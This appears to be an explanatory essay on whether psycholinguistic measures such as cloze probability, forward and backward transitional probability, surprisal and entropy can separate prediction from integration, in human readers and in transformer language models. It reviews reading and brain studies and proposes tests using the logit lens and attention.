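# Can psycholinguistic measures of word prediction show how a language model computes?

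## Prediction, integration and the measures used to study them

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people produce and understand language. Much of its work on reading concerns context. People read a word faster when it fits the words before it. They may have expected the word before seeing it, which researchers call prediction, or the word may have been easy to fit into the context once they saw it, which researchers call integration. Researchers have argued for decades about how much each process contributes. Many of the statistics they use come from counts of words in large collections of text or, increasingly, from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers can also use these statistics to study whether a language model itself predicts words, integrates them, or does both.

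Prediction here means activating information about a word before it arrives. Integration means combining a word that has arrived with the preceding context. Some contexts make prediction easy. Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), in *Prediction in reading*, give the example "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a", which almost any reader can complete with "kite". But they point out that most naturally occurring text constrains the next word only weakly or moderately.

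A word can be hard to predict but easy to integrate, as "walk" is in "take a walk". Onnis, Lim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Is the mind inherently predicting?* that many frequent English verbs, including "take", carry little meaning of their own and depend on a later word to supply it. A reader who has reached "take a" cannot easily predict "walk", because "break", "look", "seat" and many other nouns are just as possible. Once "walk" appears, though, it is easy to combine with "take a", and easier than it would be with "make a" or "get a". A fast reading time on "walk" would therefore be weak evidence that the reader had predicted it.

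*Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* (Copeland and Payne, 2026) distinguishes predictability, a property of the text (how well someone could guess a word from what precedes it), from prediction, which is something the reader does. A word can be highly predictable even if the reader predicts nothing. All the measures below describe the text or people's guesses about it, so inferring a process from any of them requires a further argument.

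### The measures

Cloze probability, the oldest of these measures, requires no corpus. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it when researchers ask them to continue a sentence fragment. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from a published set of cloze norms. The fragment was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest". If 45 out of 100 people answered "hive" (an invented figure), its cloze probability would be 0.45.

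Cloze probability is clearly related to prediction, since the people who answer see only the sentence fragment. It is less closely related to integration. *Understanding words in context*, a study of children's brain responses to words, objects that cloze ignores how well an unexpected word's meaning fits the context. "Airplane" and "teaspoon" might both have a cloze probability of zero after "went outside to fly a", though only "airplane" makes sense there. Researchers studying integration therefore usually measure plausibility, for instance by asking people to rate how likely the described event is in the real world. Cloze probability and plausibility tend to rise and fall together, so *Explaining away the impossible*, which examines the effects of plausibility on reading and memory, keeps cloze probability very low throughout and varies only the plausibility of the endings.

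Transitional probabilities are calculated from counts of words and adjacent word pairs. McDonald and Shillcock brought them into the study of eye movements with *Eye Movements Reveal the On-Line Computation of Lexical Probabilities During Reading*, which reported that they influence how long readers look at a word. Forward transitional probability (FTP) is the probability of a word given the word before it, calculated as the count of the pair divided by the count of the first word. Backward transitional probability (BTP) is the probability of a word given the word after it, calculated as the count of the pair divided by the count of the second word. Kapteijns and Hintz (2021), in *Comparing predictors of sentence self-paced reading times*, give the example "I wish you a good weekend", where FTP is the probability that "weekend" follows "good" and BTP is the probability that "good" preceded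 "weekend".

Some invented counts make the contrast clearer. Suppose that in a collection of one million words "a" occurs 20,000 times, "walk" occurs 100 times, and the pair "a walk" occurs 40 times. Then:

FTP of "walk" after "a" = 40 / 20,000 = 0.002

BTP of "a" before "walk" = 40 / 100 = 0.4

Someone who guessed "walk" after every "a" would be right once in 500 attempts. Someone who came upon "walk" and guessed that the word before it was "a" would be right two times in five. The same 40 occurrences give a ratio 200 times larger in one direction than in the other, and the whole difference comes from the denominator: "a" is very common and "walk" is not. (Because the two ratios share a numerator, anyone who knows the frequencies of the two words can convert one into the other.)

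Both measures extend to longer stretches of text. Kapteijns and Hintz also used versions with two words of context, and Onnis and Huettig (2021), in *Can prediction and retrodiction explain whether frequent multi-word phrases are accessed ‘precompiled’*, worked with four-word phrases such as "when we go out". Their backward measure divides the count of the whole phrase by the count of its last word, which gives the probability of "when we go" given "out". Onnis and Huettig link a high forward probability to activation of the last word in advance, and a high backward probability to ease of integration once that word has arrived. This link is an interpretation, because both probabilities are calculated from counts in finished text and don't measure when anything happens during reading.

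Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given its preceding context. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. If the context is only the word "a", the surprisal of "walk" in the example is −log₂ 0.002, or about 9 bits, which is its FTP converted to a logarithmic scale. In current work, the context is usually everything that precedes the word, and the probability comes from a language model because even the largest collections of text don't contain most long contexts. "Walk" might have a far lower surprisal after "After dinner they like to go out and take a" than after "a" alone.

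Contextual entropy is the uncertainty of the distribution over the next word. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, define it as the surprisal that a reader should expect on average, which is the sum of each possible next word's surprisal multiplied by its probability.

H = −Σ p(w | context) log₂ p(w | context)

Suppose that a context allows four words, each with probability 0.25. Each word has a surprisal of 2 bits, and the entropy is also 2 bits. Now suppose that another context allows only two words, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The likely word has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and the unlikely one has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but the entropy is about 0.47 bits whichever word comes.

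This difference in timing matters for any claim about prediction, because a quantity that depends on a word's identity cannot affect readers before they identify the word. The measures compare as follows.

| Measure | What one can compute before the word arrives | What the arrival of the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze probability | The spread of people's answers to the fragment | Which answer's share to use |
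| FTP | A value for every candidate word; the values sum to 1 | Which value to use |
| BTP | A value for every candidate word; the values need not sum to 1 | Which value to use |
| Surprisal | A value for every candidate word | Which value to use |
| Contextual entropy | The single, final value | Nothing |

A researcher with a table of counts could list the BTP of "a" before every word in the vocabulary without knowing which word comes next. The entry for BTP may look odd because people often say that BTP can be calculated only after the second word appears. A list of BTPs would still be a poor way to predict that word. Suppose that a rare noun occurs once in the million words, and that "a" happens to precede it. Its BTP is 1, the highest possible, while its FTP is 1 in 20,000. A ranking by BTP would put the noun above "walk" as a candidate to follow "a", although "walk" follows "a" forty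 times as often.

*Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell, 2024) turns the distinction of timing into a formal test. Each of its measures scores the possible continuations of a context against a target word. A measure is anticipatory if the score is the same for every target, and responsive otherwise. By this test, entropy is anticipatory, while surprisal, plain probability, FTP, BTP and cloze probability are responsive because their values change with the target word.

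"Responsive" describes a formula here, and it would be a mistake to read it as a description of the reader. A reader might build up detailed expectations about the next word and then slow down in proportion to how badly the actual word matched them. Surprisal would capture that slowing, and prediction would have caused it. Pimentel and colleagues make much the same observation about earlier work on surprisal, which took for granted that readers form expectations in advance but looked only at how they respond to the word that comes. (Kapteijns and Hintz describe FTP and BTP as "akin to" entropy and surprisal. The comparison is best left aside: surprisal is itself a forward measure, and entropy belongs to a context and to no word in particular.)

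### How an autoregressive language model works

An autoregressive language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, based on the tokens before it. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up their surprisals. For example, if the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the second has a probability of 0.5 given the first, the word has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 3.3 + 1 = 4.3 bits. Entropy over whole words is harder to obtain, because tokens can combine into an unlimited number of words. Pimentel and colleagues instead used the entropy over the next token, which is a lower bound on the entropy over the next word.

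Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model still common in psycholinguistics, has twelve. The vector at one token position and layer is called a hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. First, attention computes weights for the other positions and mixes in information from them according to those weights. Then a small network transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, another table, the unembedding matrix, converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

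In an autoregressive transformer, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In "take a walk", the hidden states at "walk" can draw on "take" and "a", but the hidden states at "a" cannot draw on "walk" and do not change when it arrives. If "walk" changes how the model treats "take", the change has to appear at "walk" or later. Some other designs don't have this restriction. RoBERTa, also from 2019, learned to predict masked tokens from the words on both sides. To get a next-word probability from it, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues had to place a mask at the end of an unfinished sentence, which differs somewhat from its training.

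Each position in an autoregressive model therefore involves two words. The first layer takes in the current word, and the last layer yields a distribution over the next one. In "take a walk", the word "walk" is one candidate in the distribution that the model produces at "a". One position later it is the input, and the layers combine it with "take a" to produce a distribution over whatever follows. By the definitions above, anything the model computes about "walk" at "a" counts as prediction, and combining "walk" with "take a" counts as integration. This integration also helps predict the following word, and the same layers carry out both processes. No particular layer marks the end of integrating the current word and the start of predicting the next.

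The logit lens gives a partial view of what happens in between. A researcher takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding matrix to it, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranking of possible next tokens at that depth. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues tried this with a sentence about Easter Island's ecosystem "suffering from the effects of", using Pythia, a family of models for research on training and scale. At an early layer of a small Pythia model, the top-ranked tokens were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols. At the last layer, they included "climate", "disease" and "starvation".

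### Training, output and process

The phrase "the model predicts the next word" can refer to three separate things: what the developers trained the model to output, which statistics that output matches (transitional probabilities, people's cloze responses or reading times), and which steps inside the model produce the output.

Autoregressive language models are trained to predict the next word, and *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, a comparison of GPT-2 with human listeners, treats making this prediction before the word's onset as their basic objective. The procedure guarantees that each distribution exists before the next word does, whereas researchers have had to look for evidence that human readers form any expectation at all. We therefore don't need a correlation with FTP to establish that a language model outputs predictions.

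The training objective alone does not determine which human measure a language model's output will resemble, so this has to be tested. The Pythia models all learned next-token prediction from the same text and differ in size. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the larger ones match human cloze responses better. The trend has tended to go the other way for reading times. Pimentel and colleagues chose the small version of GPT-2 because other researchers had found that its surprisal values predict reading times better than those of larger models.

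The steps are harder to identify, because different procedures can produce the same numbers. A program could store the pair counts from the example and divide 40 by 20,000 whenever it processed "a"; a neural network could give "walk" the same probability of 0.002 without storing any counts. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found a less extreme case in real models. On a set of more than 3,000 sentences, the final probabilities from GPT-2 and from a Pythia model of similar size had a correlation of 0.92. The logit lens, however, showed that the words people had supplied gained probability gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, while in GPT-2 their probability changed sharply just before the output.

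Some of that contrast may come from the lens. GPT-2 encodes tokens with one matrix and decodes them with its transpose, whereas Pythia learned a separate matrix for each task. Pythia's early hidden states could therefore contain information about likely next words in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot yet decode into those words, so the brackets and symbols at its early layers are poor evidence that the information is missing.

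## The case that the two directions separate prediction from integration

### Looking ahead and looking back

Researchers who hold this view accept that readers predict. Copeland and Payne write that psycholinguists have largely moved from asking whether people predict to asking when, why and how they do it. These researchers object that forward prediction has received most of the attention, although readers also have to look back and fit each new word to what they have already read. They use FTP as the index of looking ahead and BTP as the index of looking back. If BTP still helps to explain reading times in an analysis that includes FTP, they count the extra effect as evidence of integration.

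In the classic theories that Wong and colleagues describe, readers recognise a word from its printed form alone, and context affects only integration, which is how easily they fit the word into the sentence afterwards. Those theories lost ground from the late 1990s, but it remained difficult to tell prediction from integration. One approach uses the timing of eye movements. Wong and colleagues associate early measures, such as the length of the first fixation on a word, with word recognition, and suggest that later ones, such as how often readers go back, may reflect integration. FTP and BTP offer a way to separate the two processes by direction instead.

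Onnis and Huettig call the backward process retrodiction, and they treat probability as only one level at which to describe what a reader does. At the psychological level, they propose, readers take in a word faster when the preceding context fits it well, and a context fits well when it often precedes the word. A reader who has reached "walk" therefore doesn't have to guess that the words before it were "take a", but still reads "walk" faster because those words often precede it.

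Onnis and Huettig illustrate the mechanism with "a drink of milk" and "a drink of tea". When someone hears "a drink of", activation spreads to the words that might follow, and more of it reaches "milk" than "tea" because "milk" has the higher forward probability. "Milk" is therefore already more active when the listener hears it. It then sends activation back to "a drink of" through a stronger link than "tea" has, because "a drink of" is more likely to precede "milk". The words reinforce one another, and the listener recognises the phrase faster. This is a sketch of how the brain might process such phrases, and Onnis and Huettig recorded no brain activity to test it.

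Work outside language gives the backward direction some independent support. *Is the Mind Inherently Forward-Looking?* describes an experiment in which people watched sequences of shapes and then chose which shape reliably came before or after a given one. *Forward and backward prediction in learning and perception* draws on similar research into how people pick up regularities from exposure, and concludes that both forward and backward relations govern learning. If people learn backward probabilities, readers could be using them, but only reading experiments provide evidence on whether readers use them to integrate words.

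### The first experiments on transitional probability

The first reading experiments tested only one direction. In *Lexical statistics, predictability, and eye movements*, McDonald and Shillcock tracked people's eyes as they read pairs of sentences such as "One way to avoid confusion is to make the changes during vacation" and the same sentence with "discovery" instead of "confusion". "Confusion" is the more probable noun after "avoid" in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. The two nouns in each pair were closely matched in length and frequency, and a separate group had rated the two versions as equally plausible.

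Readers' first fixations were shorter on the more probable nouns, and the difference emerged about 150 milliseconds into the fixation, roughly when word-frequency effects appear. A second experiment gave the same result for function words after verbs, as in "preside over" and "preside from". McDonald and Shillcock argued that an effect this early could not easily come from working out the sentence's meaning, and that readers were using word statistics to predict what came next. *Eye Movements Reveal the On-Line Computation of Lexical Probabilities During Reading* added a simple Bayesian model that starts from a word's overall frequency and adjusts it by the transitional probability. This combination explained the fixation times most economically.

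McDonald and Shillcock were surprised to find that readers did not skip the more probable nouns more often. This finding fits prediction less well than their others, because someone who had already predicted "confusion" would have had good reason to skip it. Wong and colleagues report that readers usually do skip predictable words more often.

Frisson and colleagues objected that cloze probability explains the effect. The nouns that often follow a verb in a corpus also tend to be the ones people supply when completing a sentence with that verb, so comparing high and low FTP can easily mean comparing high and low cloze probability too. The plausibility ratings do not rule this out. Confusion and discovery are both plausible things to avoid, but people asked to finish the sentence might think of one much sooner than the other. If the objection is right, readers form their expectations from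 the whole sentence, and how often the two words occur together has no separate effect.

That dispute was about which forward measure to use. The materials create a separate problem for distinguishing forward from backward. In an invented corpus, "avoid" occurs 10,000 times, "confusion" and "discovery" occur 2,000 times each, "avoid confusion" occurs 50 times and "avoid discovery" occurs 5 times.

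| Pair | FTP | BTP |
|---|---|---|
| avoid confusion | 50 / 10,000 = 0.005 | 50 / 2,000 = 0.025 |
| avoid discovery | 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005 | 5 / 2,000 = 0.0025 |

"Confusion" has a tenfold advantage in both columns. This happens whenever the verb stays the same and the two nouns are equally frequent, because then neither denominator changes within the pair. Controlling for noun frequency is usually good practice, but here it means that BTP could equally explain the shorter fixations. On the view in this section, the experiments therefore cannot show that readers were predicting.

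### Are frequent phrases stored whole?

Onnis and Huettig came to BTP through a debate about memory. Bannard and Matthews had found that young children were more likely to correctly repeat a frequent phrase, such as "a drink of milk", than a less frequent one, such as "a drink of tea". Arnon and Snider had found that adults recognised "we have to talk" faster than "we have to sit". Some researchers took such results as evidence that people store frequent phrases as ready-made units. Onnis and Huettig suspected that people were instead building the phrases word by word, and that the last word was easier to predict or integrate in the frequent ones.

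They tested this on the phrases from the two studies, using new corpus counts. The phrases came in pairs that differed only in the last word, such as "when we go out" and "when we go in", and the original researchers had labelled one phrase in each pair frequent and the other infrequent. Onnis and Huettig calculated the forward and backward surprisal of each ending, using about 430 million words of American English for the adult phrases and a collection of speech to children for the others. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a phrase belongs to a given group, to see which statistics could distinguish the frequent phrases from the infrequent ones.

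| Predictor of the label "frequent" | Coefficient with frequency and study only | Coefficient with both surprisals added |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase frequency (log) | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) | −0.02 (−0.19 to 0.14) |
| Forward surprisal | | −0.52 (−0.76 to −0.27) |
| Backward surprisal | | −0.40 (−0.61 to −0.19) |

In the second model, one extra unit of forward surprisal lowered the odds that a phrase was labeled "frequent" by about 40%, and one extra unit of backward surprisal lowered them by about a third. Phrase frequency no longer had a detectable effect. The correlation between the two surprisals was only 0.18. Onnis and Huettig concluded that the apparent effects of storage may be effects of prediction and retrodiction. They suggested that people normally construct phrases but still retrieve some of them whole.

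However, much of this result follows from how the pairs were built. "When we go out" and "when we go in" share their first three words, so the ratio of their forward probabilities is exactly the ratio of the two phrase counts. The last words are about equally frequent, so the ratio of the backward probabilities is nearly the same. The ending of the phrase labelled "frequent" will therefore almost always have the lower surprisal in both directions, apart from differences between the corpora. Raw frequency does worse at recovering the labels partly because it also varies from pair to pair, so an "infrequent" phrase in one pair can be more common than a "frequent" phrase in another.

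The new analysis also collected no new reading or repetition data, and Onnis and Huettig acknowledge that it cannot directly show whether the original participants retrieved the phrases or constructed them. More usefully, they proposed that later experiments compare phrases with the same forward surprisal but different backward surprisal, and phrases with the same backward surprisal but different forward surprisal. They predicted that people would process the less surprising phrases faster in both cases.

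### Reading times

The main evidence for the view comes from Onnis and colleagues, who gave adult native English speakers two self-paced reading tasks and one eye-tracking task. In self-paced reading, people press a key to bring up each new word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, they read normally while a camera follows their gaze. Both FTP and BTP helped explain reading times beyond what known psycholinguistic predictors could explain. Onnis and colleagues concluded that it makes just as much sense to call the mind an "integration machine" as a prediction machine.

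The agreement between the two methods makes their results more credible. Readers can glance ahead and go back in eye-tracking studies, but not in the usual form of self-paced reading. A BTP effect that appears in both is therefore unlikely to come from rereading.

The inference from that effect to integration is weaker, because it assumes that FTP accounts for everything readers predicted. FTP in its basic form uses only one word of context, but readers can predict from the whole sentence. Surprisal theory starts from this idea and ties reading difficulty to a word's probability given all of its context. If the prediction that FTP misses correlates with BTP, its effect will appear in a regression as an effect of BTP and be mistaken for integration. The conclusion would be safer if BTP still explained reading times after controlling for a forward measure that uses the full context.

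Another check would be to compare BTP with an independent measure of integration, such as the integration cost in dependency locality theory, which is higher the further a word is from the earlier words it depends on. Demberg and Keller's *Data from Eye-tracking Corpora as Evidence for Theories of Syntactic Processing Complexity* tested this cost on the eye movements of ten people who read 51,000 words of newspaper text. The cost predicted reading times for nouns and verbs but not for words in general. BTP between neighbouring words does not depend on distance, so the two measures could easily identify different words as hard to integrate. If BTP effects were also concentrated in nouns and verbs, that would be some reason to think that both measures track the same process.

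Whether BTP or FTP better predicts reading times may depend on the kind of phrase. McConnell (2023), in *Individual Differences in Holistic and Compositional Language Processing*, cites earlier experiments in which BTP predicted reading times for pairs such as "vast majority" better than FTP did, more so for speakers of English than of Korean. In such English pairs, the noun comes last and carries most of the meaning, so readers may gain more from connecting it to its modifier than from guessing it in advance. *Usage-Based Individual Differences in the Probabilistic Processing of Multi-Word Sequences* likewise treats forward and backward probability as measures of anticipation and integration, and examines how they vary with age and reading experience.

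McConnell's own experiment instead treats BTP as a measure of how prominent a whole pair is relative to its parts. In the corpus behind it, "absolute silence" occurs 154 times and "silence" occurs 36,701 times as a noun, so the pair's BTP is about 0.004. Participants read such pairs at their own pace and completed several tests of cognition and personality. BTP had a larger effect on people who were good at focusing on a single item despite distracting surroundings, and on people who preferred to attend to the small shapes in a figure over the large shape they formed. McConnell concluded that some readers put a pair together from its parts while others retrieve it as one unit.

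Onnis and Huettig used backward probability to argue that people need not store frequent phrases whole, while McConnell used it to represent how strongly a phrase stands out as a whole. Onnis and Huettig treat these as competing explanations, but a fast reading time on "silence" after "absolute" is compatible with both. A researcher would need evidence beyond the reading time to choose integration over retrieval, and McConnell looked for such evidence in the tests of individual differences.

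### Brain responses to adjectives and nouns

Rodriguez, Flower and Pylkkänen (2025) more recently used the kind of design that Onnis and Huettig had asked for. In *Backward surprisal in serial and parallel reading*, a conference poster from New York University, they chose adjective–noun phrases that vary separately in the two directions.

| | Low backward surprisal | High backward surprisal |
|---|---|---|
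| Low forward surprisal | romantic comedy | lunar calendar |
| High forward surprisal | live coverage | untitled piece |

"Calendar" is a likely noun after "lunar", but most uses of "calendar" in a corpus don't follow "lunar". "Live coverage" has the opposite pattern, since many different nouns can follow "live" but "coverage" often comes after it. Participants read the phrases during magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The two words appeared either one after the other or at the same time.

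Backward surprisal had a clear effect between 207 and 300 milliseconds in the left anterior temporal lobe, a region that earlier work had linked to combining words. This location is consistent with the effect reflecting integration. Forward surprisal had effects in three regions, but they were only marginal after statistical correction. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the backward effect as earlier and more reliable than the forward effects. The earliest forward effect began at 203 milliseconds, though, so the claim about reliability is better supported than the claim about timing. An early backward effect also fits poorly with the older approach, which assigned early effects to word recognition and late ones to integration.

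Researchers generally expect a stronger response to a more surprising word, but here the response was stronger when the adjective was less surprising given the noun. That agrees with Onnis and Huettig's sketch, in which words that belong together reinforce each other's activation. But they had also suggested that higher surprisal in either direction would go with a larger N400, a brain response that occurs around 400 milliseconds after a word and is smaller when the word is predictable. The New York effect began earlier than the N400 usually does, so it does not contradict that suggestion outright. Still, anyone who uses BTP to look for integration has to state in advance whether easy integration should produce more activity or less.

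The parallel condition is harder to interpret. The backward effect was consistent whether the words appeared one after the other or together, and the forward effects did not differ detectably between the two conditions. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that both predictive and retrodictive processes are active even when the words appear together. But readers have much less opportunity to predict a word that is already on the screen. They might still have read the adjective first. If they did not, forward surprisal can affect the brain without any prediction, and the link between FTP and looking ahead is weaker. The forward effects were marginal, so they leave both possibilities open.

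### Carrying the test over to a language model

No published study appears to have regressed a language model's internal quantities on both FTP and BTP, so the test described here is a proposal. Using a language model removes one of the main uncertainties in the human experiments. Because an autoregressive model has no access to later words, a researcher knows whether the model computed a given quantity before or after it received a word, and can check whether the difference between FTP and BTP matches that division.

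A model has no reading time, however. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, however poorly the token fits its context, so something else has to take the place of reading time. For each candidate quantity Q, the researcher could fit a regression over many pairs of neighbouring words:

Q = b₀ + b₁ log FTP + b₂ log BTP + controls

The coefficient b₁ gives the contribution of FTP when BTP stays constant, and b₂ gives the contribution of BTP when FTP stays constant. Both probabilities should come from corpus counts. If FTP came from the model itself, it would match the model's surprisal by definition. (The controls need care, because the frequencies of the two words fix the relation between FTP and BTP.)

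Four quantities seem worth testing. In "take a walk", the surprisal of "walk" and the probability that the logit lens gives it at each layer can both be computed from the model's processing up to "a". The other two quantities can be measured only after the model receives "walk" as input. One is the change in the hidden state at "walk" from each layer to the next. The other is the attention weight from "walk" to the word before it. Each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer) computes its own weight.

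| Quantity | Before or after the word arrives | Expected if the two directions separate prediction from integration | Expected if forward prediction accounts for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Before | FTP predicts it; BTP adds nothing | FTP predicts it; any contribution from BTP reflects prediction that FTP misses |
| Layerwise probability | Before | FTP predicts it, more strongly in later layers; BTP adds nothing | The same as for surprisal |
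| Change in hidden state | After | BTP predicts it beyond FTP | Less expected words cause larger changes; BTP adds nothing once full-context surprisal is included |
| Attention to the previous word | After | BTP predicts it beyond FTP | BTP adds nothing beyond full-context surprisal and the previous word's usefulness for predicting what follows |

The first two rows are a control. The model cannot integrate "walk" at "a", so a measure of integration alone should be unrelated to either quantity there. If BTP improved the prediction of surprisal, it would have to reflect some part of prediction that FTP does not capture. That would also cast doubt on the reading experiments, since a BTP effect on reading times could arise in the same way.

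BTP should have its effect in the last two rows, but researchers need to specify the sign of that effect beforehand. Easy integration might mean a small change in the hidden state, by analogy with reading times, or a large one, by analogy with the New York recordings. A researcher who accepted either result would almost certainly find support. The layers at "walk" also help predict the following word, so the regression should include the contextual entropy after "walk".

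The small GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. If BTP had no relation to attention in any of them, testing each head separately at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about seven significant results by chance. To guard against this, a researcher could pick out promising heads on one set of sentences and test them on another. Phrases like those in the New York study would be suitable, and a model can process thousands of them.

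An effect of FTP alone at "a" and an additional effect of BTP at "walk" would best support the view. BTP would then be a credible index of integration in the model tested, which would lend some support to reading it the same way in people. If BTP had no effect at "walk", that would count more against BTP as a measure of integration than against the model. Attention combines "walk" with the words before it by design, so the model would still be integrating, and BTP would have failed to detect it.

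## The case that forward prediction accounts for both

### Surprisal theory

Surprisal theory holds that a reader's effort on each word is proportional to the word's surprisal given everything before it, whether the word is improbable because of its meaning, its grammar or its rarity. Integration, or fitting the word into the sentence, adds no further effort, so the theory needs no separate measure of it.

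*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed surprisal as a measure of the effort of parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Hale's model keeps every structure compatible with the words so far and gives each a probability. A new word rules out some of those structures, and the effort depends on how much probability they held.

The main example was "the horse raced past the barn fell", the best-known garden-path sentence. A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one structure and then turns out to have another. Most people take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell", which shows that the horse that fell was one someone had raced past the barn. Hale used a small grammar whose key probabilities came from newspaper text. Surprisal was at most 1 bit for each word before "fell" and 5.9 bits for "fell" itself.

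Older theories attribute the difficulty to reanalysis, in which readers commit to one structure, find that it fails and build another. Hale's model needs no reanalysis because the correct structure is among its candidates from the start. The model also correctly predicts that "resigned" is harder in "the banker told about the buy-back resigned", where its surprisal is 6.7 bits, than after the clearer "the banker who was told about the buy-back", where it is 5.9 bits. But the difference is less than one bit, and researchers later argued mainly about whether such differences are large enough to explain the difficulty.

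### Levy's identity

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same measure by starting from integration. On this account, understanding part of a sentence means giving a probability to each possible interpretation of the whole. A new word changes those probabilities, and the difficulty of the word is the size of the change. Levy measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of each interpretation's new probability over its old one and averages the results, weighted by the new probabilities:

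D = Σ P_after(T) log [P_after(T) / P_before(T)]

Each interpretation T contains both the sentence's structure and every word in it, so the words read so far rule out any T that doesn't begin with them. The proof then has four steps.

1. Before the new word, an interpretation that fits the words so far has the probability P_before(T) = P(T) / P(words so far). The denominator is the total probability of all the interpretations that fit.
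2. After the new word, an interpretation that still fits has the probability P_after(T) = P(T) / P(words so far + new word). The others drop to zero.
3. Dividing the second expression by the first cancels P(T) and leaves P(words so far) / P(words so far + new word), which equals 1 / P(new word | words so far).
4. This ratio is the same for every surviving interpretation, so the average of its logarithm is just that logarithm. Therefore D = −log P(new word | words so far), which is the word's surprisal.

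Suppose that a reader has reached "They take a" and considers four ways in which the sentence might go on. The probabilities are invented.

| Continuation | Before "walk" | After "walk" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk home | 0.15 | 0.6 | 4 |
| walk outside | 0.10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| break | 0.45 | 0 | |
| seat | 0.30 | 0 | |

"Walk" had a probability of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so its surprisal was 2 bits. Both remaining interpretations became four times as probable, and log₂ 4 is also 2. If integrating "walk" means updating beliefs about the sentence, its forward probability already measures how much integration it required.

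Levy used this theory to explain McDonald and Shillcock's early finding that a word was easier or harder to read depending on its probability given the next word. He argued that English is highly redundant, so a word's BTP will generally correlate with its probability given everything before it, even after accounting for FTP. The BTP effects that Onnis and colleagues found could have the same origin.

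However, an identity can equally support the claim that prediction explains the difficulty of integration or that integration explains the effects of predictability. Levy leaned towards the second explanation, in which a partial analysis of the sentence already implies expectations about coming words, so readers need not calculate them separately.

Kuperberg and Jaeger (2015), in *What do we mean by prediction in language comprehension?*, show that surprisal theory requires prediction only in what they call the minimal sense, which is that context changes the reader's state before the word arrives. A reader who expects to read about a boy flying a kite might activate the sounds of "kite" in advance, or might wait for the word and only then use the expectation to select the right sounds. Parsing models like Levy's do not include the advance activation, so surprisal theory could be true of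 a reader who activates nothing specific to "kite" before seeing it.

### What the identity assumes

The proof assumes that each interpretation determines the exact words of the sentence. Interpretations in the everyday sense don't, because people can express one meaning in several ways. Suppose a reader is certain what someone sat down on, and speakers call it a "sofa" half the time and a "couch" the other half. "Couch" then has a surprisal of 1 bit but doesn't change the reader's beliefs about the meaning. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024), which restates the proof, calls the assumption "perhaps unrealistic".

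Without it, surprisal splits into two parts:

surprisal = size of the belief update + remainder

The remainder is the surprisal the word would still have for someone who already knew the meaning, averaged over the reader's updated beliefs. Neither part can be negative, so surprisal is at least as large as the belief update and can be much larger.

Vigly's *The Cost of Information* illustrates the gap with a typing error. After reading "I want to visit England because I love the quaint English", a reader gives a probability of 3/4 to "countryside" and 1/4 to "language". The next word is "langauge", a misspelling with a probability of 1/8 if the writer meant "language". Its overall probability is therefore 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, a surprisal of 5 bits. The reader's belief in "language" rises from 1/4 to 1, an update of 2 bits. The other 3 bits of surprisal come from the spelling.

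Vigly tested the idea with self-paced reading, using expected and unexpected words with and without typing errors. Language models gave misspelled words high surprisal whether or not the intended word was expected. Human readers slowed down relatively little for a misspelled word if they had expected the intended word. The experiment shows that readers can easily integrate a very improbable string of letters when it has the meaning they expected. Typing errors are an extreme case, though, and the two quantities may usually be closer in carefully edited text.

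The identity is also exact only if the reader tracks every possible interpretation. Levy accepts that readers may track only a few, which would make the identity approximate, though work on automatic parsing suggests that a few analyses usually hold most of the probability. Levy also assumes that a larger divergence takes more effort to process. One of his reviewers pointed out that a large change in a set of probabilities need not take more work than a small one. Levy answered that the brain plausibly represents probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes would use more resources.

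### Evidence from reading

If effort is proportional to surprisal, halving a word's probability should always add the same amount of reading time, whether the probability drops from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.1 to 0.05. Smith and Levy (2013) found this linear relation between surprisal and reading time, and Shain and colleagues (2024) found it again with surprisal from modern language models. Vigly, who disputes the result, acknowledges that most studies of the question have supported it.

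The linear relation between surprisal and reading time extends the effect of forward probability to words that nobody would guess. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, point out that a rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should affect reading time as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.99. A cloze test with 100 people could hardly distinguish the first two values, but language models can assign different probabilities to such unlikely words. Shain and colleagues found that the models' surprisal values explain reading times better than cloze probability does. If readers benefited only when they had guessed the right word, differences in probability among such unlikely words should not affect reading times.

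Vigly found that self-paced reading times for a collection of stories rose along a curve instead of a straight line, more steeply at higher surprisal, and that the curve was more pronounced for more accurate language models. This would change the formula for effort, but forward probability would still determine effort, since any rising curve gives equally surprising words the same expected reading time.

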